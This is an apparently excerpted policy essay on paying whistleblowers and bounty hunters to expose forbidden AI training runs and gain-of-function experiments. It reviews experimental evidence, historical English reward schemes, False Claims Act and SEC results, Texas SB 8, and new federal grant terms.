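Money influenced only eight of the 30 informants, and it might have been the sole motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. But only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how many people would respond to a reward.

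Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only people whose reports succeeded. They tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but had too little information to publish the results. The sample is also small, mostly American and biased towards famous cases, which probably explains why so few people sought anonymity. Whistleblowers may also exaggerate their moral motives, although Beri and Baker checked their accounts against other sources.

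A study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers found that integrity, justice and altruism were their main motives, even though the False Claims Act could have paid them a share of the money recovered. Half reported stress-related health problems. This suggests that many informants have moral reasons to report but still need money and protection to cope with the consequences.

For AI, Beri and Baker recommend a share of the penalty similar to the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, or more if the penalties are too small to compensate informants for their lost careers. They cite OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At a 30 percent share, the fine would have to be about $333 million to match that bonus, even if the informant were certain to win. Few engineers receive such offers, but a reward that would change a technician's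 life might not interest a leading AI researcher.

Beri and Baker would consider giving auditors smaller rewards, since finding violations is already their job. They also suggest introducing rewards gradually, because companies might use a very generous programme as an excuse to resist audits. This gradual approach seems politically sensible, but the early rewards might be too small to attract the best-informed engineers.

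### Can payment put people off?

If most informants act from conscience, paying them might weaken their moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (2023) as a review of experiments that finds conflicting evidence. The paper is mainly a laboratory experiment on protecting whistleblowers, but it briefly discusses two studies of payment that reached different conclusions.

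*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants played managers, employees and members of the public. Managers could break the rules to benefit themselves and their employees at the public's expense. Employees could report their managers, which cost the employees money in some versions and earned them a reward in others. In some versions, members of the public could also send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

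Butler and colleagues found that rewards made employees significantly more likely to report, and the prospect of public judgment didn't weaken the effect. Rewarded whistleblowers even got more approval. Public judgment itself made employees more likely to report when the public knew it had lost money, but less likely when it didn't know. The researchers therefore recommend shielding whistleblowers from public scrutiny when the harm is hard to see. This probably applies to a forbidden experiment that hasn't hurt anyone yet, since the public may see only that a technician got rich at her colleagues' expense.

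Fiorin (2023), in *Reporting peers' wrongdoing*, found that paying informants could reduce reporting. Fiorin asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. When the government would see the reports, only 10 percent of employees offered payment reported an absence, a lower rate than among those not offered it. When the researcher promised not to pass the reports on, payment raised the rate from 6 to 12 percent. Employees apparently disliked being paid only when their reports could harm a colleague.

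The Afghan study involved real colleagues, which makes it more convincing than a game between strangers. But missing work is much less serious than running an experiment that could start a pandemic, so a technician may feel less guilty about reporting such an experiment. She may feel more like the Afghan employees if she thinks the experiment is useful science. The law could let her refuse the money or give it to charity, although colleagues might still assume she reported them for profit.

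### False tips

Wallmeier's own experiment shows that protection can encourage false reports as well as true ones. The 147 participants were students. Some played managers, who could embezzle money from a third party, and others played employees, who said whether they would report their manager for embezzling and whether they would do so even if the manager hadn't embezzled. Afterwards, the manager could invest money with the employee or take some of the employee's money.

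"Immunity" prevented managers from taking money from anyone who had reported them, and "anonymity" hid the report until the manager had decided.

| Protection | Would report real embezzlement | Would make a false report | Managers who embezzled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% |

With both protections, embezzlement nearly disappeared, but more than half of the employees were willing to accuse an honest manager. They could protect their money with a false report, and the rules didn't punish lying. Managers also became less willing to cooperate with employees, which Wallmeier attributes to a loss of trust.

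Investigations in this game always found the truth, so honest managers paid for the investigation but never a fine. Real investigators have limited time and make mistakes. *Whistleblower Protection*, by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, reports another experiment, in which unfounded claims made prosecutors less willing to investigate, so protection deterred less wrongdoing than intended. The problem was smaller when protection depended on the facts rather than on what the employee believed. But this stricter rule could leave an honest technician without protection if she misunderstood an experiment.

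Extinction Bounties proposes paying only after a conviction, which removes the reward for hopeless accusations. But a 2 percent chance of winning $10 million is still worth $200,000 on average, so a bounty hunter could profit from weak cases that cost less than that to bring.

Penalties for lying would discourage people who know their claim is false. Suppose a false report has a 5 percent chance of earning $3 million, which makes it worth $150,000 on average. If the authorities catch half of all liars, a penalty above $300,000 makes lying unprofitable. But honest informants may worry that a court will wrongly decide they lied. In the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, severe retaliation requires a larger reward, which requires a tougher penalty.

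The standard of proof has a similar trade-off. If it is too strict, nobody bothers to report, and if it is too loose, people report innocent companies as well as guilty ones. Either way, companies have little reason to obey the law. Buccirossi and colleagues find that more accurate courts are the only remedy that helps in every respect, although accuracy costs money. They think rewards are unsuitable where courts make too many mistakes, which is another reason to base a bounty on a missing licence.

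Courts could also require a second witness. Pei and Strulovici (2021) model a case with two potential accusers and find that if wrongful convictions must be rare, the court should convict only when both accuse the suspect. That rule could make small projects almost impossible to prosecute. If two people know about a pathogen experiment and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one will, but only a 4 percent chance that both will. Accepting laboratory records in place of the second witness would help.

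Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than their chance of succeeding. They want an AI whistleblower office to have enough staff to sort tips, unlike the SEC, whose team of 30 to 50 people receives tens of thousands a year. But sorting takes time even with enough staff, and an illegal training run might finish before anyone reads a true report about it.

### Retaliation in a small industry

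Beri and Baker recommend offering witness protection to anyone who receives violent threats and banning employers from retaliating against informants. They also suggest an advice service for people who are distressed or unsure whether they have seen a violation.

A ban on retaliation works best against an employer who sacks or demotes someone. It is much harder to prove that other companies have quietly agreed not to hire her. Beri and Baker note that AI researchers form a small social circle, so an engineer could lose her friends as well as her career. In *International criticism of whistleblower rewards shown to be unsubstantiated*, Iwasaki told Whistleblower Network News that legal protection doesn't fully prevent informal blacklisting, and that rewards should make up for the risk. The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, but the point seems right for an industry with few leading employers.

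An informant may wait years for a reward, and she gets it only if the case succeeds, so she can't rely on it for living expenses. The government could instead replace her salary from the day she reports, but this resembles the immunity that encouraged false reports in Wallmeier's experiment. Paying her only while investigators consider her report credible would reduce that problem, though her income would then depend on their judgment.

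Anonymity could protect an informant's career from the start. Beri and Baker would let people report through a lawyer or an anonymous website, and would protect the office's files against hackers. How well anonymity holds depends partly on the type of bounty. Butler and colleagues point out that SEC investigations protect an informant's identity, while an informant using the False Claims Act has to file a lawsuit, which exposes hers.

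Anonymity is hardest to keep in small projects. If five people, including the scientist in charge, know about an experiment and one reports it, the scientist has only four suspects, and a copied document may show which of them had access. Two of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity later lost it. Some informants may be safer in public, because an employer might hesitate to punish someone in the public eye.

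### Informants who took part

Some experiments support rewarding people who took part in the violation. Butler and colleagues describe a price-fixing experiment in which rewarding the first participant to confess led to many reports and strongly deterred cartels. But in an experiment on bribery, amnesty and rewards deterred one-off deals much better than deals between people who kept working together. Researchers who have worked together for years may be more like the people in those repeated deals.

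Someone might organise a violation and then collect the reward for reporting it. The law could exclude organisers, but they might get a junior colleague to claim the reward and share it with them. The law could instead pay only innocent informants and offer participants immunity without a reward. Buccirossi and colleagues suggest something similar for cartels, where an innocent employee could earn the reward for exposing the cartel and participants could then testify without one. A court may find these participants more believable because they don't profit from a conviction. Paying only innocent informants wouldn't work if everyone who knew about the project had taken part.

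### Reports that spread dangerous knowledge

Unlike most evidence of financial fraud, evidence of dangerous research may be unsafe to copy. To prove that a laboratory made influenza more transmissible, a technician could send its protocol and the virus's genetic sequence, but these might help someone else repeat the experiment. An engineer might copy an illegal AI model to prove that it exists.

Bounty hunting would make this worse, because people could sell such evidence to hunters and insurers, each of whom would keep a copy. With an informant reward, only one office needs to receive the evidence. That office could have secure storage and a few specialists with permission to read technical material, although it would be an attractive target for spies and hackers.

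Collecting less technical detail from informants would be safer. An informant could give the laboratory's address, the date of the experiment and the name of the strain, and leave inspectors to seize the protocol. The law could set a reward for this information and offer nothing extra for technical files. But a report with so little detail is harder to tell from a false one, and the laboratory may destroy its records before the inspectors arrive. An offence of working without a licence would help here too, because proving it requires much less technical detail.

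A trial could also reveal a dangerous protocol, since the defendant must be able to challenge the evidence. A judge could close part of the hearing and let the defendant's experts examine the protocol in a secure room, but the public would then find it harder to tell whether the verdict was fair.

Informants may also publish the evidence themselves if officials ignore them. Half the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider. All four who sought anonymity gave their information to journalists or WikiLeaks. Going public can be a good way to expose fraud or unlawful surveillance, but it would be a terrible way to report a recipe for a more transmissible virus. An office that replies quickly and explains what it is doing would give a frustrated technician less reason to publish the protocol.

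## What happened where bounties were tried?

Governments have paid informants and private prosecutors for centuries, and they usually measure the results by the money recovered. This can be misleading, because a bounty could recover billions every year without deterring anyone, and would recover nothing if it deterred every violation. Recovering money is still useful against fraud, because it repays the victims. It would do very little after a pandemic, so a bounty on dangerous research has to prevent violations to be worth having. Prevention is harder to measure, since nobody can count the experiments that people decided not to run.

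### Informers and thief-takers in England

Until the nineteenth century, victims brought most criminal cases in England themselves. One prosecution in 1829 cost £6 6s. 8d., or about 69 days' wages for a farm labourer (Koyama 2012, *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England*). Many victims gave up or settled privately with the thief, which saved them money but left him free to steal again.

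Parliament tried to get more convictions by paying for them. From 1692, people who caught a highwayman and secured his conviction could collect £40, more than most labourers earned in a year. Later statutes offered rewards for convicting burglars, coiners and other offenders.

Some men made a living from these rewards and became known as thief-takers. The most famous, Jonathan Wild, ran a gang of thieves in London. He charged victims for the return of goods his own men had stolen, and collected rewards for turning in thieves who crossed him. The authorities hanged him in 1725.

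In the 1750s, thief-takers led by Stephen MacDaniel persuaded poor young men to rob someone who was secretly a member of the group, then had them convicted and shared the reward. In 1754 they accused Joshua Kidden of a robbery that had never happened, and he was hanged. Landes and Posner's argument that true accusations are usually easier to prove than false ones failed here, because the thief-takers supplied both the victim and the witnesses.

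Another scandal in 1816, in which a London officer arranged burglaries to earn the rewards, helped persuade Parliament to abolish the fixed payments in 1818. Judges could still compensate people for their trouble and expenses. We can't tell whether the rewards reduced robbery because, according to Koyama, nobody has estimates of the number of offences committed before the mid-nineteenth century.

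Common informers, who sued for fixed penalties under old English statutes, mostly pursued lesser offences, such as breaches of trade and licensing rules. Many preferred to threaten a suit and accept a private payment, which was quicker than going to court. Parliament began to restrict these settlements in 1576 by requiring the court's permission.

Informers could produce many convictions without doing much to reduce the offence. After the Gin Act of 1736, they earned £5 for reporting people who sold gin on the street without a licence. Thousands of cases followed, and crowds beat some informers to death. But by 1743 distillers were making more spirits than before the Act, and Parliament replaced it with a milder law.

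England abandoned these schemes partly because of abuse and partly because it had built an alternative, professional police. London got a professional force in 1829, and every county and borough had to have one from 1856. Parliament abolished the remaining common informer suits in 1951.

The English also had a private arrangement somewhat like Hanson's. Victims and potential victims formed associations that helped members pay to prosecute offenders and rewarded people whose information led to a conviction. Koyama describes them as clubs that combined insurance with deterrence, though they insured victims rather than potential offenders.

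### How much does the False Claims Act recover?

According to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, the highest annual total so far. Nearly four-fifths of this, over $5.3 billion, came from suits whistleblowers started. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, up from 980 the year before, and the government opened 401 investigations.

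The government hadn't collected all of this money. According to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026), the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen, which was still on appeal. Without it, the total would be about $5.2 billion.

Only 35.7 percent of 3,269 completed health-care whistleblower suits recovered any money, according to *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud* (Leder-Luis 2023). Among the successful suits, the median settlement was $1.5 million, though a few very large cases raised the average to $22.7 million. The median whistleblower in those suits received $250,000. The median suit took 2.6 years.

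### Did the lawsuits prevent fraud?

Leder-Luis also tried to measure deterrence in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. Leder-Luis used 325 press releases to group suits over similar conduct, then chose the four groups that had produced more than $100 million in settlements and were visible in Medicare's payment records.

Leder-Luis used a method called synthetic control to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits. For three of the groups, the method combined other kinds of medical spending into an artificial series that matched the suspect spending before the first suit. The fourth comparison used hospitals in states where nobody had sued over the same conduct.

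Fraudulent spending often grows unusually fast, so Leder-Luis allowed the comparison spending to come from a different period. For example, if spending on one treatment began to grow rapidly in 2003 and spending on another did so in 2008, the later one could serve as the comparison for the earlier one. The saving was comparison spending minus actual spending over the five years after the first suit, less any extra spending on substitute treatments.

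| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to get extra payments for very expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses, such as headaches | $600 million | –$42 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients for a spinal procedure that didn't require a stay | $214 million | $281 million |
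| Hospitals admitted other patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

The Botox case shows that enforcement can recover money without preventing further spending. The government recovered $600 million, but Medicare's spending on the suspect injections was slightly higher than the comparison. One likely reason is that American regulators approved Botox for migraines about two months after the settlement.

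The first case accounts for 92 percent of the total saving. The other three together saved about $1.5 billion, compared with settlements of about $1 billion. The extra payments in the first case had peaked at more than $500 million a month and fell by more than half after the lawsuits. Medicare also tightened its payment formula in 2003, which may explain some of the fall, although the scandal probably helped bring about the new formula.

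The estimated saving also depends on how fast spending would have grown without the lawsuits. It is $5.56 billion if spending would have stayed flat, and $13.7 billion if it would have kept rising in a straight line. An estimate that removes changes affecting all the spending in a given month is $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost three times the settlements, so these suits probably prevented a lot of fraud.

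This result may not apply to other suits, because these were some of the largest successful cases and represent about 7 percent of all health-care settlements. Leder-Luis also measured the effect of particular lawsuits and did not compare the False Claims Act with having no such law. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any other kinds of fraud that the suits deterred.

Leder-Luis cites other research with similar findings. Investigations under the Act reduced the number of angioplasties, a heart procedure, at the hospitals involved, and enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices. But a 2005 study found that extra enforcement by government investigators also reduced fraud. Punishment may deter people however the state learned about the offence. If so, the main benefit of a bounty is that it exposes cases the state would have missed.

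Health-care whistleblower suits cost the public little. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on them in 2018, though this excludes what whistleblowers and defendants spent on lawyers.

In Leder-Luis's model, bounties also have a weakness that matters for dangerous research. A whistleblower and her lawyer will sue if the chance of winning, multiplied by her share and the expected recovery, exceeds their costs. The recovery depends on damage already done, so an employee who exposes a fraud in its first week may prevent ten years of losses but earn almost nothing. The technician who reported the influenza experiment before anyone fell ill would have no damages to share, so her reward would have to come from a fixed fine for the experiment.

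### What has the SEC's programme achieved?

The number of tips to the SEC has risen since 2023, while the number of enforcement actions has fallen by more than half.

| Year to September | Tips | Tips from the same two people | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | $255 million to 47 people | 583 |
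| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | $60 million to 48 people | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | – | $158 million to 65 people | 348 |

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives the figures for 2024 awards. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives the figures for 2026 awards and the enforcement totals.

Two people sent more than half of the tips the SEC received in 2024. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* notes that without them the number of tips would have stayed roughly level from 2022 to 2024, or perhaps fallen slightly. Artificial intelligence may make this problem worse. Whistleblowers' lawyers say it is already causing a surge of tips, though they expect some to lead to good cases (Jarvis 2026).

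The SEC usually decides on an award long after the tip, so the rise in awards in 2026 doesn't mean that recent tips were better. It first has to investigate, win the case and consider everyone who claims a share. It also has to collect the money before it can pay. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one informant who helped staff understand a complicated set of transactions and qualified for an award, but received no payment because the SEC hadn't collected anything.

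Payment can also lag behind the award. In 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million but granted only about $60 million in new awards, so most of the money was for awards it had granted earlier.

The SEC denied awards to 275 claimants in 2025, almost six times as many as it rewarded. It also reduced eight awards because the informants had waited too long to report, which partly addresses the concern that rewards encourage people to let a violation continue.

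Successful claims vary widely in size. By August 2026 the SEC had awarded about $88 million that year, according to Whistleblower Network News. Three people received nearly 90 percent of it, in awards of $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, while 14 others received less than $500,000 each. An engineer deciding whether to risk her career couldn't reasonably expect one of the largest awards.

In the first ten years of its whistleblower programme, the SEC received more than 52,000 tips and awarded over $1.1 billion to 214 people. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* points out that these figures don't measure how much fraud the programme prevents. More tips could mean that more people report fraud, or that there is more fraud to report.

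The economists Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to the threat of whistleblowers by the SEC's programme with companies that already faced a similar one. State pension funds had invested in the second group, and their states already let whistleblowers sue over fraud that harmed those funds. After the SEC's programme began, accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by very roughly 10 to 20 percent relative to the others. This is some evidence of deterrence, but it relies on frauds that eventually came to light. It also comes from a period when the SEC brought more cases than it does now, and a reward for tips should deter less if companies expect the agency to ignore most of them.

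### Paying when prosecutors file charges

The Justice Department's Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, announced on 20 October 2026, is meant to shorten the wait for rewards. Informants can receive $10,000 to $30,000 when their information leads to criminal charges. The programme covers health-care fraud and fraud on programmes run by eight federal agencies. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) reports that it has an initial term of three years and $25 million from the Treasury. If all the money went to awards, it would fund between 833 and 2,500 of them.

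The Justice Department says paying informants earlier gives them "certainty and speed" (*Justice Department Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program To Combat Fraud*, republished by Eurasia Review). Informants can still claim a larger reward from another programme if the case later brings in a lot of money.

The law firm Benesch objects in *Cash At Indictment* (2026) that charges are only accusations, and notes that a grand jury, which decides whether to indict someone, hears only the government's side. The department alone decides who gets an award, and nobody can appeal. Experts quoted by Bantz (2026) think the programme could uncover more fraud but also attract many poor tips, which would burden businesses and the department's staff.

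These concerns are reasonable, but paying only after a conviction is also risky. The thief-takers earned nothing unless the defendant was convicted, which gave them a strong reason to lie in court. An informant who has already received $20,000 has less reason to lie, unless she also hopes for a larger award at the end.

Benesch also complains that the programme pays for tips about frauds that failed or caused little loss. This would be an advantage in policing dangerous research. An informant who exposed an illegal training run on its second day could be paid even if nobody had been harmed and the developer had no money.

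The amounts are probably too small for this purpose. An engineer who expected to lose $6 million in future earnings would get back at most 0.5 percent of that. The payment might still cover a technician's rent for a year while she waited for a larger reward.

The programme also excludes people who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, although the department can make exceptions for the least culpable. The department announced an earlier programme with a similar exclusion in 2024. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Stephen Kohn on the Justice Department Plan to Offer Whistleblower Awards*, Kohn, a whistleblowers' lawyer, claims that the exclusion would cut off 95 percent of the really good sources, because people who know about these crimes have usually taken part in them. The true share may be lower, since at most a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were complicit, although their cases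 covered many kinds of wrongdoing.

Compliance staff who learn about a fraud through their work generally have to raise it with their employer and wait at least 120 days before they can qualify for a bounty. This gives the company time to correct an honest mistake, but it would be a poor rule for training runs, which could finish in that time.

### Texas deterred abortions with very few lawsuits

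Texas's privately enforced abortion law, Senate Bill 8 (SB 8), took effect on 1 September 2021. It banned most abortions from about six weeks into a pregnancy. Almost anyone could sue a person who performed or "aided or abetted" a forbidden abortion, but nobody could sue the patient. A successful plaintiff would receive at least $10,000 per abortion plus legal costs.

Texas clinics performed about half as many abortions that September as a year earlier, according to researchers at the University of Texas. Hardly anyone had sued. Alan Braid, a doctor in San Antonio, announced in a newspaper that he had performed a forbidden abortion, partly to create a test case for the law. Three people sued him, and in December 2022 a judge dismissed one of the suits because the plaintiff had suffered no injury.

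Clinics complied because losing a case would be expensive and winning one would achieve little. A clinic that won still had to pay its own lawyers, and another plaintiff could sue over the same abortion. A court order blocking the law offered little protection, because if a higher court reversed the order, plaintiffs could sue over abortions performed while it was in force. A federal judge suspended the law in October 2021, but only a few clinics resumed later abortions in the two days before an appeals court restored it.

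The deterrence calculation helps explain this. If a clinic earned $600 from an abortion, a 6 percent chance of having to pay $10,000 would cancel that out, even before legal fees. Clinics operated openly, so they were likely to be sued if they defied the law. The main uncertainty was whether the courts would uphold it, and a small chance that they would was enough to deter them.

This uncertainty differs from the fuzzy boundary that Extinction Bounties recommends. Clinics could usually tell which abortions the law forbade, but it was less clear who counted as helping with one, and doctors were unsure how far the medical emergency exception went. Some doctors reported delaying treatment for patients with serious complications. Uncertainty can therefore deter conduct that the legislature has deliberately protected.

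Nearly 1,400 Texans a month also went to clinics in nearby states for abortions during the rest of 2021, so the total number of abortions fell by less than the number in Texas. A developer that could train its model abroad could avoid a bounty law in the same way.

The experiment lasted only about a year. After the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, a broader state ban with criminal penalties took effect, which made it hard to separate the effect of private suits from that of the ban.

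### Which results apply to dangerous research?

None of these programmes closely matches a bounty on dangerous research.

| Programme | Could the state easily miss violations? | Few, identifiable actors? | Clear rule? | Harm too large to pay for? | Evidence of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English thief-taker rewards | Partly: victims knew about a robbery but often not who did it | No | Yes | No, though many thieves were poor | None that is reliable |
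| False Claims Act | Yes | Many actors, but the government knows whom it pays | Sometimes | No | Good for a few large suits |
| SEC rewards | Yes | Many actors, mostly identifiable | Sometimes | Rarely | Moderate |
| Justice Department's 2026 programme | Yes | Many actors, often identifiable | Sometimes | Rarely | Too new to have any |
| Texas's SB 8 | No: clinics operated openly | Yes, a few dozen clinics at most | Mostly, except for helpers and emergencies | No | Strong in Texas, weaker once travel is included |

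The results about detection seem the most likely to apply to dangerous research. Insiders exposed hidden frauds that left records, and ship crews exposed illegal dumping. An unlicensed experiment would leave records too. New York's idling programme is less relevant because idling happens in public.

The estimates of deterrence are harder to apply to dangerous research. Hundreds of hospitals had been billing Medicare in similar ways, so one lawsuit could warn all the others. If only three laboratories in the world were secretly working on a forbidden virus, catching one would warn just two more, and the one caught might already have caused a pandemic. A bounty on dangerous research would have to deter the first violation. The savings in Leder-Luis's study came after the first lawsuit, so they are weak evidence about whether a bounty could do that.

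Texas's SB 8 deterred people before anyone had won a case. A similar law would probably have the most effect on established AI companies and university laboratories, which work openly and expect to keep operating. The penalties would need to be much larger than $10,000, because a new AI model can be worth billions. We can learn much less from the Texas results about secret projects, where nobody outside would know whom to sue.

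The English experience suggests that staged violations are a real danger when rewards are large. Staging could do more harm with pathogens than with robberies. MacDaniel's gang could choose a victim who wouldn't get hurt, but someone who staged a convincing influenza experiment might have to make the virus. Paying for reports of preparation would reduce this risk, because investigators could reward an informant for evidence of a plan, an order for materials or a false licence application before anyone had anything dangerous to release.

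## Can people already be paid for reporting banned biological research?

No American law specifically offers a bounty for reporting dangerous gain-of-function research. But the government has told agencies to include its limits on this research in federal grants, with wording that could make violations subject to the False Claims Act. A laboratory that took federal money while doing banned work might owe the government damages, and the person who exposed it could claim a share.

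### The new grant terms

In Executive Order 14292, the White House told agencies to include four terms in every life-science grant and contract. The July 2026 U.S. government policy that implements the order keeps three of them, with some changes.

| Subject | Executive order, May 2025 | Policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The recipient agrees that compliance "in all respects" is "material to the Government's payment decisions" | The recipient confirms that compliance is "material to the United States Government's payment decisions" |
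| Certification | The recipient certifies that it "does not operate, participate in, or fund" certain research | No equivalent term |
| Responsibility | A recipient's violation "may be considered a violation of such term by the recipient's employer or institution" | A recipient's violation "may be considered a violation by the recipient's employer or institution" |
| Penalty | Possible "immediate revocation of ongoing Federal funding", plus "up to a 5-year period of ineligibility" for life-sciences grants | Possible "immediate revocation of ongoing federal funding", plus "up to a 5-year period of ineligibility" for life-sciences funds, and "additional penalties consistent with existing Federal law and regulations" |

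Neither text offers informants anything. Any reward would come through the payment term, which refers to the False Claims Act's definition of "material".

Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to add the policy's terms, according to a law firm's guide, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026). The order set no deadline for adding its own terms. An insider would therefore have to check which terms her laboratory's grant contains.

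### From the grant to the reward

Suppose the influenza technician works at a private university that has a $2 million federal grant. A case might go like this:

1. The scientist applies for the grant and states in writing that his project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. A university official certifies that the application is accurate.
2. The agency awards the grant, with the new terms. The scientist makes the virus more transmissible while the university keeps drawing the money.
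3. The technician sees the real protocol and files a qui tam suit under seal. Only the government receives a copy.
4. The government has at least 60 days to investigate, and the court can give it longer. It then joins the suit or lets her continue alone.
5. If the university settles or loses, the technician receives up to 30 percent of the money.

The seal suits dangerous research fairly well, because it keeps the protocol out of public view and avoids warning the laboratory, which might then destroy its records. But the experiment can continue while the case is sealed. The agency could cut off funding immediately, although this might reveal the investigation.

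### Falsity and knowledge

The Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or knowingly uses a false statement material to such a claim (Branch 2026, *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*). The technician must therefore prove that a claim or statement was false, that the university or the scientist knew it, and that the falsehood was material.

The scientist's written statement is the most obvious falsehood. If his protocol lists greater transmissibility as an aim, the person reporting him can show that he sought one of the outcomes in the government's definition. She must still persuade the court that the research could have had serious consequences for society, which is much harder.

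It also matters when he decided to run the experiment. If he thought of it a year after winning the grant, his original statement was true. The case would then depend on later documents, such as progress reports and requests for payment. Baer considers it an open question which of these include a promise that the work complies with the policy.

The technician might find it easier to judge a project that has gone through federal review, because the scientist must then follow an approved plan for avoiding dangerous work. The technician can compare that plan with what happens in the laboratory. The plan is similar to the narrow licence discussed earlier.

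*31 USC 3729* defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and it requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. So a scientist who avoided asking whether his work met the definition could be liable, but an honest mistake wouldn't be enough. If he consulted the university's reviewers and wrote down a sensible reason for his answer, the technician would probably lose, even if the court later disagreed with that answer.

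The university might also say it didn't know what he was doing. The grant terms allow the government to treat his violation as the university's, but they don't settle whether the university knew about it.

The agency's own penalties are broader. Under the July policy, it can withdraw funding from someone who fails to recognise that his research has unexpectedly become dangerous, but the technician gets no share of such a penalty.

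### Why the contract can't settle materiality

Under the U.S. Code (2010), a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or could influence it. The new grant term helps the technician because the university has agreed in advance that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay.

But in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that labelling a requirement a condition of payment doesn't by itself make it material. The label is relevant, but courts also consider how serious the violation was and how the government has treated similar ones. If the government kept paying in full when it knew the requirement was being violated, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

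Without this limit, the words "in all respects" could turn trivial breaches into fraud. For example, the July policy requires annual training, and a university might lose one scientist's training record. A court is unlikely to believe that the agency would have refused to pay over one missing record.

A secret experiment to make influenza more transmissible would make a much stronger case, because the government refuses to fund any such work and suspended dozens of projects in 2025. The technician's case would be weaker if the agency had read the protocol and kept paying.

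Georgia Tech made this kind of argument when two former members of its cybersecurity team sued over military research, alleging that a laboratory had failed to meet the government's security standards and had reported a false assessment score. Georgia Tech replied that the Defense Department hadn't stopped or tried to recover any payments despite the allegations, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit For $875K*. The parties settled before the court ruled on that argument.

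The government is already testing a similar term for discrimination law. A January 2025 executive order told agencies, in almost the same words, to make compliance with that law material to payment, and the Justice Department now uses the False Claims Act against some diversity programmes. The Federal Bar Association's *Qui Tam News* (2026) calls the legal basis for these cases unsettled. A Justice Department official has defended the Act as a "flexible tool", but Mondaq's *Top 10 Takeaways On FCA Enforcement* questions whether such cases have enough to do with protecting public money.

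In April 2026, IBM agreed to pay about $17 million to settle the first major case of this kind, while denying liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). The settlement shows that the threat of a suit can make a company pay, but it leaves open whether a court would accept the legal theory. Gain-of-function cases would face the same doubt, because the government would mainly be objecting to the danger rather than the money.

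### How much would a $2 million grant pay?

The Act triples the government's damages. If the university drew the whole $2 million because of a false statement, it would owe $6 million. The technician would receive $900,000 to $1.5 million if the government joined her suit, and $1.5 million to $1.8 million if it didn't.

This assumes that the damages equal the whole grant. The university could argue that it did useful research with some of the money. But in a case against the company Lithium Power Technologies, an appeals court counted as damages everything the government had paid because of the false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Lithium Power Techs., Inc. v. United States*. The court also let the suit continue even though the former employee who brought it had signed an agreement giving up legal claims against the company. That could matter to a technician who signed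 a similar agreement when she left her job.

The same calculation for other grants gives very different results:

| Federal money drawn | Triple damages | Insider's share if the government joins | Insider's share if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $300,000 | $45,000–75,000 | $75,000–90,000 |
| $2 million | $6 million | $900,000–1.5 million | $1.5–1.8 million |
| $20 million | $60 million | $9–15 million | $15–18 million |

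The table leaves out a separate penalty that the Act adds for each false claim. That penalty depends on how many false claims the university made, so it doesn't rise with the danger of the research either.

Suppose a tuberculosis project with a small chance of doing serious harm has a $20 million grant, while a scientist uses a $100,000 grant to make influenza more transmissible. Damages based on the grant would be 200 times larger for the tuberculosis project. In the earlier example, an influenza experiment with $1 billion of expected harm and a 50 percent chance of detection called for a $2 billion fine. Triple damages on the $2 million grant would be $6 million, or 0.3 percent of that fine.

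Smaller damages could still deter a laboratory with little to gain. If it expected to gain $2 million from the experiment, a $6 million payment would deter it when the chance of having to pay was above one in three. Damages on the $100,000 grant would be only $300,000, which would not deter the same laboratory even if it were certain to pay.

The funding ban could be a much bigger threat. A university that receives $50 million a year in federal life-sciences funding could lose up to $250 million over five years. But the ban would also punish hundreds of scientists who had nothing to do with the experiment, and the technician might lose her own job, so agencies may be reluctant to impose it.

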